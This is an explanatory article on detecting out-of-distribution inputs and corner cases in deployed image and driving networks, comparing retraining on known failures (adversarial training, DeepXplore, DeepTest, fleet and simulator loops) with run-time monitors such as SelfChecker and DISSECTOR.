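# Detecting corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs in deployed neural networks, and the limits of retraining on known failures

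## What corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs are

A neural network that classifies images can only output labels that occur in its training examples. Suppose engineers train a network on photographs of cats and dogs, then show it an airplane. The network has no label for airplanes, so it outputs "dog", perhaps with 98% confidence. Engineers who put neural networks into cars, aircraft or hospitals have to expect such inputs, and they need a way to recognise them and decide what to do with the failures they find.

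Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the cat-and-dog classifier as a hypothetical example of how such an error can happen. The network is trained only to tell cats from dogs. If an image of an airplane happens to contain the visual cues that separate the two animals, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog, although an airplane looks like neither.

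The network first turns the image into features, a layer of internal values. From the features it computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The denominator sums over only the known classes, so the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" add up to 1 whatever the image contains, leaving none for "neither". If the airplane produces a logit of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", then $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, so "dog" gets 148.4/151.1, or 98.2%. Logits of −1 and −5 give the same 98.2%, because softmax depends only on the difference between logits. An image that fits both classes badly can therefore receive as high a confidence as a clear photograph of a dog.

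### Two ways for data to shift

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe the source as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In a covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but the correct labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives images that look different but still show cats and dogs. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, which changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$, as when the same classifier receives an image of an airplane.

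Semantic shift and covariate shift can occur separately or together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Its example of semantic shift is a vision system that has no category for bicycles, and its example of covariate shift is one that has to work at night among familiar objects. An unknown bicycle at night would involve both shifts.

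Researchers also grade semantic shifts by distance. Near-OOD inputs resemble the known classes, as a wolf resembles a dog, and far-OOD inputs, such as an airplane, do not. Benchmark builders usually sort whole datasets into one group or the other. One version of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, treats the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection as the known classes. According to *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the near-OOD datasets in that version are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

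Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on the classifier's purpose. Most designers want a classifier to keep recognising a cat when the light changes, so most OOD research focuses on new classes. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may prefer to reject anything that differs from the training data. They also distinguish OOD detection from related tasks. Open-set recognition has much the same goal, but researchers usually test it by holding out some classes of one dataset instead of using a second dataset. Outlier detection means finding unusual items in a dataset that is already complete, with no separate training stage.

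### Corner cases

Engineers of automated vehicles more often speak of corner cases, but they have not agreed on one meaning. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, proposed that a corner case exists when a modern automated driving system cannot predict a relevant object in a relevant location. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image is unpredictable but does not count, because it is in the sky and the car can ignore it. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path does not count either. A strange event that the system can predict is also excluded, because the ordinary controls will deal with it.

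In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) adopted this definition and used five levels of corner case, ordered by how hard they should be to detect. The top level covers scenarios, which unfold over several video frames and include merely "risky" situations that are already familiar from the training data, such as overtaking a cyclist.

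Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to defining corner cases by example. Lists of examples include traffic jams as anomalies, yet the automated systems that BMW and Daimler have put on the road operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues instead define an input $x$ with correct label $y$ as a corner case if and only if $P_D(x,y) \approx 0$, where $P_D$ is the distribution of the training data that the developers collected. They divide corner cases into semantic ones, where a new object appears in an otherwise familiar image, and covariate ones, where the whole image changes but its labels remain known.

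| Level | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues | Place in the scheme of Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A leaf falls on the windshield | Covariate |
| Domain | After the Channel Tunnel, everyone drives on the left | Covariate |
| Object | A bear stands in a residential street | Semantic |
| Scene | A tree lies across the road after a storm | Semantic, if the model is sensitive to where objects are |
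| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Partly outside it: one image lacks the necessary context |

Schmidt and colleagues note that, under this definition, an input stops being a corner case once engineers add it to the training data. This makes the definition less useful for judging whether retraining works, because the input no longer counts as a corner case even if the retrained network still mislabels it.

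Other authors define corner cases by the model's errors. In their survey of safety methods, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) found that some researchers use "corner case" for any input that makes a model misbehave, and others use it for rare combinations of input values. They chose the first definition and noted that a corner case need not be rare. A workable compromise is to define a corner case as a rare or unusual input or situation on which the model is likely to fail, whether or not it is out of distribution.

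### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, so that the model errs. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the usual formula. Starting from an input $x$, the attacker looks for

$$x' = x + \delta, \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad \text{such that } f(x') \ne f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\delta$ is the alteration, and $\epsilon$ is its maximum size. With $p = \infty$, for instance, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$.

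Researchers disagree about how to classify such inputs. Yang and colleagues and Karunanayake and colleagues count them as covariate shift, while *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts them as errors on in-distribution data. Both choices are defensible. The altered picture is almost identical to an ordinary one, which is a reason to call it in-distribution, but a camera would almost certainly never produce that exact pattern of pixels.

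Some failures resemble those caused by adversarial attacks, although no attacker is involved. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. According to Karunanayake and colleagues, the vision system had mistaken the trailer's white side for bright sky. They call this a natural adversarial example, but "corner case" describes it better because nobody had added a perturbation $\delta$ to the input.

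### Source, rarity and error

Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, whether it is rare, and whether the model will get it wrong.

Whether an input comes from a new source, whether it is rare and whether the network gets it wrong are separate questions. When a hospital replaces its scanner, every later image comes from a new source, but none of them is rare. A person on crutches may appear in only a handful of the million frames that a car manufacturer recorded for training; those frames are rare but come from the same source as the rest. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give examples of how errors can differ from both, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network still recognised a cat after they had brightened the picture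 by a factor of four, a strong covariate shift, but it misclassified a frog in a picture they had not altered. It also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, which are as clearly in-distribution as any input can be.

Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a model labels correctly its scope. Two networks trained on the same data will have different scopes. Inputs from new classes are always outside the scope, since a cat-and-dog classifier cannot label an airplane correctly. Many inputs from known classes are outside it too, because the classifier also mislabels some cats and dogs.

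There is also no sharp boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. In the brightness experiment, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original pictures to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. The definition sets no cut-off along this range, so whoever builds a test has to choose one.

Aviation engineers add a further distinction, the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They checked its 12,212 synthetic training images against the permitted range of positions and angles, and only about 64% fell inside. The rest would have been in-distribution for a network trained on the full set, and outside the conditions for which anyone intended to use it. (They removed these images before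 training.)

The categories overlap but are not the same. The bear in the street is probably both a corner case and out of distribution. Overtaking a cyclist can be a corner case because it can be dangerous, even though the training data contain many cyclists. The brightened cat is out of distribution under most definitions, but it is not a corner case because the network handles it. An adversarial picture of a dog is a corner case because it is designed to make the model fail, but people disagree about whether it is also out of distribution.

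### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A run-time detector scores each input or prediction while the system is in use and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It may compute the score from the features, the logits or the input itself. A simple score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability, so low confidence gives a high score. The ten inputs below, with invented values, show how such a detector performs on the cat-and-dog classifier.

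| Input | Highest probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, sharp photo | 0.99 | 0.01 | normal |
| Airplane | 0.98 | 0.02 | OOD |
| Dog, sharp photo | 0.97 | 0.03 | normal |
| Dog, from behind | 0.94 | 0.06 | normal |
| Cat, asleep | 0.90 | 0.10 | normal |
| Truck | 0.85 | 0.15 | OOD |
| Horse | 0.75 | 0.25 | OOD |
| Cat, half hidden by a curtain | 0.65 | 0.35 | normal |
| Chair | 0.60 | 0.40 | OOD |
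| Frog | 0.55 | 0.45 | OOD |

With the threshold at 0.12, the truck, horse, chair and frog raise an alarm, so the detection rate (the share of anomalies that raise an alarm) is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The half-hidden cat also raises one, so the false-alarm rate (the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm) is 1 out of 5, or 20%. Increasing the threshold to 0.38 removes the false alarm on the cat, but the detector then misses the truck and horse as well as the airplane, and the detection rate drops to 40%. A threshold low enough to catch the airplane would not be useful, because it would also reject four of the five normal pictures.

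AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two most common summary figures in the literature. It is the probability that a random anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a random normal input. The table contains 25 pairs of an OOD input and a normal input, and the OOD input has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC does not require a threshold or depend on how often anomalies occur in use.

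FPR@95 sets the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. With only five normal pictures, the detector has to accept all five, so it accepts every picture with a score up to 0.35. These include the airplane, truck and horse, which are three of the five anomalies, so FPR@95 is 0.60. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is easy to misread. Yang and colleagues, like most of the field, treat normal inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector accepts, and a low value is good.

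### Finding failures and repairing them

A detector handles one input at a time and leaves the model unchanged, whereas model debugging is a repeated cycle that aims to change the model. Engineers begin by finding failures, which can be largely automated. Houben and colleagues describe DeepTest, a tool that alters driving images in ways that should not affect steering, such as changing the contrast, and records a failure if the steering angle changes. Another tool, DeepXplore, modifies an image until three networks for the same task disagree about its label. Bolte and colleagues suggest running a corner case detector over recorded video so that developers store and label only the unusual stretches.

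Engineers next group the failures by cause. Suppose a car's vision system has missed twenty pedestrians, twelve against a low sun and eight with walking frames. These are two separate faults, and training on pictures of walking frames will probably do little to fix the low-sun failures. Engineers then repair each fault, most often by retraining, which means further training on data that include the failures already found. (Adversarial training is a variant that uses deliberately altered inputs.) Finally, they test the low-sun repair on low-sun pictures that weren't used to make it, and on ordinary pictures in case the network has become worse at something it used to do correctly. They carry any remaining failures into the next round.

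Supporters of retraining think that enough rounds of retraining on known failures will produce a model that handles nearly every input. Supporters of run-time detection answer that there will always be new kinds of failure, so a deployed system must check each input and, when a check fails, do something safe such as stopping or handing over to a person. Critics such as Guérin and colleagues think that "out of distribution" is the wrong thing to detect, because safety depends on whether the model's answer is wrong, not on where the input came from.

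## The case for retraining on known failures

When a programmer fixes a bug in ordinary software, the program stops making that mistake. Supporters of retraining want to handle neural network errors the same way. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the DeepTest tool, make this comparison and say that once engineers find an input that causes an error, they can add it to the training data and perhaps also change the network's structure.

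The argument for retraining is most persuasive when a fault keeps recurring. If a car's vision system has missed twelve pedestrians against a low sun, a good run-time detector would make the car brake or call for help whenever somebody crossed in those conditions, whereas a successfully retrained network would recognise the person and let the car drive normally. The engineers do the work once and copy the new weights to every car. They also learn from each failure what data to collect next, which they would not learn from another million ordinary frames.

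Fail-safe responses carry their own risks. For example, a car that stops in a motorway lane because of a false alarm creates a hazard. The strongest form of the case for retraining is that, after enough rounds of repair, the remaining failures will be so rare that a fallback would cause more harm than it prevented, so the model can run without one.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the variant of retraining with the clearest mathematics. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst altered copy of each picture instead:

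$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is a search for the most damaging alteration $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The computer holds the weights fixed, works out how the loss depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. It then cuts back any change larger than $\epsilon$ and repeats:

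$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y))\big)$$

After several steps, the training procedure holds the alteration $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered picture correctly. A different alteration may be the worst one for the new weights, so the next round repeats the search.

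A toy classifier with two-pixel pictures shows the effect. Suppose its "dog" logit exceeds its "cat" logit by $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2$. A picture of a dog with pixel values 0.5 and 0.6 gives $z = 0.3$, or 57% for "dog". If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the worst alteration lowers the first pixel to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.7. This gives $z = -0.2$, so the classifier outputs "cat". One training step on the altered picture (with loss $-\ln p_{\text{dog}}$ and step size 1) changes the weights from 3 and −2 to about 3.22 and −1.61, which raises $z$ to 0.16. The weights have kept their signs, so this alteration is still the worst. The classifier therefore correctly labels every picture within 0.1 of the original, including pictures the search never tried.

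A deep network is harder to repair because its loss varies with the input in complicated ways, so the search may miss the worst alteration. The repair also covers only the alterations that the formula allows, and no change of 0.1 per pixel will turn an ordinary pedestrian into one with a walking frame.

Some failures are more useful for retraining than others. In *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) score each failure by adding a little noise to the altered picture several times and averaging the probability the network gives to the same wrong label. In their illustration, three noisy copies get 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, for a score of 0.57. A high score suggests that the failure is part of a region of failures. Retraining on high-scoring cases improved robustness by 11% to 18% more than retraining on randomly chosen ones.

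Wang and colleagues also point out that the comparison with software is imperfect. A programmer can check a fix by rerunning the test that exposed the bug, but a retrained network may pass that test only because it has memorised the answer.

### DeepXplore

Adversarial training starts from pictures with known labels. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, wanted to find failures without paying people to label anything, so they compared several networks built for the same task. Their program starts with a picture that all the networks assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random and changes the picture to maximise

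$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms push network $j$ away from the class while the others stay with it. The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no earlier test input has activated, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. Pei and colleagues included this term because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault. They called the share of neurons that a set of tests activates its neuron coverage. (According to Wang and colleagues, later studies found only a weak link between this kind of coverage and the failures that a test set exposes.)

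The program follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, as in the inner search of adversarial training, but it may make visible changes. For pictures, Pei and colleagues allowed only a uniform change in brightness, a rectangle that blocks part of the view, or small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. One driving network correctly predicted a left turn on a stretch of road. When the program darkened the picture slightly, the network predicted a right turn, into the guardrail.

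Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, which included driving video, handwritten digits and malware. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, they found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. They labelled these inputs by majority vote, on the assumption that the majority is more likely to be right. This saves a lot of labelling, but if two of the three networks share a fault, retraining on the majority label can teach the third the same mistake. The search also misses faults that all three networks share, because it only finds inputs on which they disagree.

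DeepXplore tested retraining on three small networks that had been trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Adding 100 inputs that DeepXplore had generated and training for five more passes through the data improved accuracy by 1–3% more than adding 100 random or 100 adversarial inputs. But recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task, and the three networks already scored between 98.3% and 99.0%, so the experiment could show little about dangerous failures.

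Another of their experiments is a better example of removing a fault at its source. They relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, trained a network on the corrupted set, and generated inputs that this network classified as "1" and a cleanly trained one classified as "9". They then searched for the training images most similar to these inputs and identified 95.6% of the corrupted examples. Engineers could delete or relabel such examples instead of using more training to compensate for them. However, the method required a cleanly trained network for comparison, which a team that does not know its data are corrupted is unlikely to have.

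### DeepTest

DeepTest needs only one network. Tian and colleagues took road images with known steering angles and altered them in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. Nobody has to label the altered images, because a little fog should not change where the car steers. The tool reports an error when the new steering angle $\theta_t$ breaks the rule

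$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the human driver's angle and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. Some tolerance is necessary because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer false reports but misses more real errors.

With $\lambda = 5$, the tool reported 6,339 errors in three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. Tian and colleagues checked them by eye and judged 130 to be false positives. The errors were concentrated in different conditions for different networks. Fog accounted for 4,112 of the 4,854 errors in a network called Rambo, but only 135 of the 393 in one called Epoch.

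They then added synthetic fog and rain to a set of driving images and retrained Epoch with a random 66% of the altered images included in its training data. They tested it on the remaining 34% and their unaltered versions. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 25-degree maximum, so the square root of the mean squared error, multiplied by 25, gives a typical error in degrees.

| Test images | Mean squared error before | After | Typical error before | After |
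|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.09 | 7.9° | 7.5° |
| With fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 10.6° | 7.9° |
| With rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 9.0° | 6.6° |

Retraining removed nearly all of the extra error due to fog, and the network got slightly better on clear images too. But Tian and colleagues tested it on the same two changes they had used in retraining, fog and rain, and made them with the same image filters. The network steered more accurately in artificial rain than on the original images, which may mean that it had adapted to the filter more than to rain. They did not test whether training on fog and rain helps with snow or glare. A typical steering error of 7 or 8 degrees is also far too large for a car with no fallback.

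### Repairs tested on real photographs

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, set a harder test by looking for failures in a simulator and measuring the repair on real photographs. Their network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, building and so on. A search program moves a virtual car around a simulated town to look for varied scenes that the network labels badly. Simulated streets look artificial, so a second network, trained on photographs of European cities, makes each scene realistic before the first network labels it. The simulator supplies the correct labels.

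They added up to 900 of these images to 2,975 real ones, retrained the network, and measured how closely the pixels it labeled as car matched the true car pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. On real photographs, the median score rose from 0.82 to 0.90, and the 5th percentile, which describes the worst cases, rose from 0.00 to 0.34. The median reached 0.84 with longer training and no new images, 0.85 with random realistic images added, and 0.84 with a rival method that only changed the weather in existing pictures.

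This is better evidence than DeepTest's. Fixing the failures found in simulation also reduced errors on real streets, so the two evidently shared causes. However, the real photographs came from the same collection as the original training data, so they were in-distribution and could not show whether the repair carries over to new kinds of failure.

Attaoui and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of the Martian surface, scoring all the terrain classes together. The median score rose from 0.44 to 0.53, but the 75th percentile fell from 0.77 to 0.69, so the network seems to have lost some accuracy on images it had handled well. Extra training without the new failure images lowered the 75th percentile further, to 0.63, so those images probably did not cause the drop.

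### Retraining with fleets and simulators

Developers of automated cars now run this cycle continuously. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's process. A model called the Critic reviews recordings from the driverless fleet and flags poor driving. Waymo generates a better way of handling each event, trains the driving model on it, and tests the result in a simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. The new version goes onto the road only after it passes the company's safety review. The driving model is also trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards and penalties for its actions.

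Self-driving and customer-owned cars supply an enormous amount of data. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its fleet covers millions of miles a week, and automatic labelling tools sort the useful recordings. Tesla collects data from its customers' cars. The trade news site Teslarati reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, put the volume at 500 years of driving per day, from which software picks out the most valuable training examples.

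Even fleets of this size rarely encounter the strangest events, so developers simulate them. Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a large, varied set of videos. Engineers can type a description, rearrange the road or change the car's route, and the simulator produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

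In its World Engine project, the research group OpenDriveLab rebuilds the scene of each real failure as an editable 3D model, generates harder variations, and trains on those. Cusumano-Towner (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no human driving data. The driving model learned entirely in simulation, gaining 42 years of experience per hour on one eight-GPU machine, and eventually averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. That average also comes from simulation, so it leaves out any kind of incident that the simulator cannot produce.

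Waymo's accounts explain how the cycle works but do not report how often a repair succeeds. The design may also have a weakness. Waymo compares a driving model without a good Critic to a student who grades his own homework, but it derives the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model misrepresents some kind of event, all three may inherit the mistake.

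### What the position has to assume

Retraining on known failures can make a model safe only if failures share causes or engineers can list the kinds of failure in advance.

Suppose a fleet fails once every million miles. If ten causes contribute equally, each produces a failure every 10 million miles. In 200 million miles, the fleet will meet each cause about twenty times, and engineers can repair them all. If a thousand causes contribute equally, each produces one failure per billion miles and has only an 18% chance of appearing in 200 million miles. Even if engineers perfectly repaired every cause they had seen, the fleet would still fail at about 82% of the original rate, or once every 1.2 million miles.

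Nobody knows which of these two cases is closer to real traffic. Rambo's errors were concentrated in fog, which supports the idea of shared causes. But Tian and colleagues chose the nine kinds of change themselves, so their experiment could not reveal a long tail of other causes. They say their list is not exhaustive.

Listing the kinds of failure works well when the list is narrow. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, describe a tool called VeriVis that can check every rotation of a picture within five degrees. This is possible because pixels have whole-number values and positions, so the rotations produce only a finite number of different pictures. But this check covers only one picture and one kind of change. For other pictures, Pei and colleagues rely on the usual machine learning assumption that what a network learns from representative data will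 hold for new data from the same source, but out-of-distribution inputs break that assumption by definition.

A generative simulator makes the list much longer, but a person still has to request each unusual case, such as an elephant, or a search program has to find it by chance. Waymo writes that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and gives this as a reason to simulate. Its cars also carry a separate safety system, which it calls a "hard backstop", that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, so Waymo has not adopted the strongest form of the position.

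## The case for checking every input at run time

A program that asks for a date of birth usually checks the entry before using it. If someone types 31 February, the program rejects it. The programmer did not have to foresee that mistake, because the check defines which dates are valid and excludes everything else.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deep Validation* that a deployed neural network should validate its inputs, as ordinary programs do. Engineers cannot currently build a fault-free network, and they cannot generate every real corner case for training, so any network they deploy will still have faults.

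Other researchers share this view. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions*, treat cases that nobody considered during training as invalid inputs and propose a tool to identify them. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, argue that adversarial training cannot include all possible perturbations and makes training take much more computation.

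The comparison with ordinary programs is imperfect. A program can check a date against the rules of the calendar, which exist independently of the program, but there are no such rules for photographs of dogs. The best available substitute is the training data, so a detector for neural networks typically learns what normal inputs look like and flags any input that differs too much from them.

Breitenstein and colleagues warn against relying on detectors trained on examples of anomalies. No large dataset contains every type of corner case, and such a detector may specialise in its training examples and miss unknown kinds. The researchers conclude that methods trained only on normal data, or without labels, currently seem the most effective.

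### Why detectors look at hidden layers

A network's own confidence is a poor check on its predictions. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In 75% of its wrong predictions, the network assigned a softmax probability above 70% to the class it predicted.

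Comparing pixels does not work well either, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. It is more promising to compare activations, the numbers computed by each hidden layer between input and output, because later layers tend to give similar activations to pictures of the same class. If the network labels a picture "dog" but the activations look unlike those for the dog pictures in the training data, the label is suspect. Detectors that make this comparison are often called monitors.

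### Deep Validation

According to AISecPaperShare, a blog that publishes notes on research papers, Deep Validation fits a one-class support vector machine for each class at each layer. This kind of model learns a boundary around most of a set of examples, without counterexamples. A network with ten classes and eight monitored layers would need 80 boundaries.

When the network gives a new picture $x$ the label $\hat y$, the monitor measures how far the activations $h_l(x)$ at each layer $l$ lie from the boundary for that class. If $g_{l,\hat y}$ is this distance, positive inside the boundary and negative outside, the total discrepancy is

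$$D(x) = -\sum_l g_{l,\hat y}\big(h_l(x)\big)$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose an ordinary dog photograph gets distances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 at three layers, so $D = -1.2$. An airplane that the network labels "dog" gets 0.1, −0.6 and −0.9, so $D = 1.4$, and a threshold of 0 separates the two. The first layer alone would not have raised the alarm for the airplane, perhaps because it responds only to edges and colours, but the negative distances at the other two layers push $D$ above the threshold. However, if one layer's distances are usually ten times larger than the others', that layer practically determines the sum.

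### SelfChecker

SelfChecker, a monitor by Xiao and colleagues, takes a vote across a network's layers. It builds on an earlier finding that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in a middle layer but outputs a wrong one.

SelfChecker first estimates how densely the training examples of each class fill each region of a layer's activations. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training example and averages the curves. For a single neuron with training values $v_1, \dots, v_m$, the density at a new value $v$ is

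$$\hat f(v) = \frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m} K\!\left(\frac{v - v_i}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the standard bell curve and $h$ sets its width. Suppose the neuron had values of 1 and 2 for two training dogs and 4 and 5 for two training cats. With $h = 1$, a new value of 2.5 has a density of 0.24 under "dog" and 0.07 under "cat", so this layer votes for "dog".

At run time, SelfChecker counts how many layers' predictions match the network's final label, and provisionally raises an alarm if fewer than half do. In Xiao and colleagues' illustration, a network with three convolutional layers labels a handwritten 6 as "1", while its layers predict 1, 6 and 6. Only one of the three matches the label, so the alarm is correct. For a handwritten 3 that the network labels correctly, the layers predict 3, 3 and 2, so SelfChecker raises no alarm.

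Some layers' votes are unreliable, so SelfChecker chooses a separate set of layers for each label the network can give. It tries every combination on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training, and keeps the one that best separates right predictions from wrong ones. A network with 20 layers has more than a million combinations to try for each label. SelfChecker then uses a second set of layers to produce an alternative label. It cancels any provisional alarm from the first vote if this label matches the network's, and raises an alarm if the first vote raised none but the labels differ.

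Across ten pairings of networks and image datasets, SelfChecker raised an alarm on an average of 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm about every five seconds.

Xiao and colleagues also tested SelfChecker on two networks that steer a car. On one of them, DAVE-2, it detected 201 of 203 anomalies, while another detector, SelfOracle, caught 156. But SelfChecker's F1-score, which reflects both missed anomalies and false alarms, was only 49.88%, which implies roughly 400 false alarms, or two for every correct alarm.

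In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) reran SelfChecker's published code on CIFAR-10 and got similar results. The network mislabelled 1,955 of 10,000 test pictures. SelfChecker detected 1,251 of these errors and raised 239 false alarms. Preparing the monitor took 32 minutes and about 40 gibibytes of memory, for a network that is small by current standards.

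SelfChecker did much worse on tables of bank and medical records. It would not run on them until Pinconschi and colleagues changed its density estimation. The modified version caught none of 33 errors on one network that predicts credit risk. They also report false-alarm rates above 70% for most of the networks trained on bank marketing data, but something seems to be wrong with these figures, because they imply that one network made 538 errors when, according to the same study, it made 202.

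### DISSECTOR

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) base their monitor, *DISSECTOR*, on how a network's predictions change from layer to layer. They expect confidence in the final answer to grow steadily when the network can handle an input, such as an ordinary picture, and expect confused predictions at intermediate layers when it cannot.

To get intermediate predictions, DISSECTOR attaches a small classifier to each of several hidden layers and trains it to predict the label from that layer's activations. At each of these layers, it compares the probability of the network's final prediction with that of the most probable other label. It then combines the results into one score, giving later layers more weight because uncertainty in an early layer is normal.

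Suppose a network labels an image "dog" and three intermediate classifiers give "dog" probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.97. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 0.85. If the network also labels an airplane "dog", the intermediate probabilities for "dog" might be 0.70, 0.30 and 0.60, with a weighted average of only 0.52. The final probability could be 98% in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference.

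Wang, Xu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.8935 for separating inputs that the network can handle from those it cannot, with a best of 0.9894. The check took 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds. Xiao and colleagues object that this timing covers only the final analysis and leaves out the intermediate classifiers, which a deployed system would also have to run.

They also point out that DISSECTOR comes without a rule for setting the alarm threshold. When they chose the threshold on validation data, DISSECTOR caught 60.13% of wrong predictions on average, almost exactly as many as SelfChecker. Its false-alarm rate was higher, at an average of about 7.7% over the same ten pairings, and it exceeded 20% for both networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. A good AUROC can therefore go with an impractical number of false alarms. (Since Xiao and colleagues developed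 SelfChecker, they were not neutral judges.)

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced surprise adequacy in 2019 to help engineers choose test inputs. It measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data. *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (2021) modifies the distance-based version of this measure to find corner cases.

One version, likelihood-based surprise adequacy, is the negative logarithm of the kernel density. In the one-neuron example above, the density of 0.24 under "dog" gives a surprise of $-\ln 0.24 \approx 1.4$, and a rarer value would give a higher surprise.

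The distance-based version compares two distances. Let $a(x)$ be the activations of the new input. The monitor finds the nearest training example $x_a$ with the same label as the one the network has just given. It then finds the training example $x_b$ from any other class that is nearest to $x_a$. The score is

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|a(x) - a(x_a)\|}{\|a(x_a) - a(x_b)\|}$$

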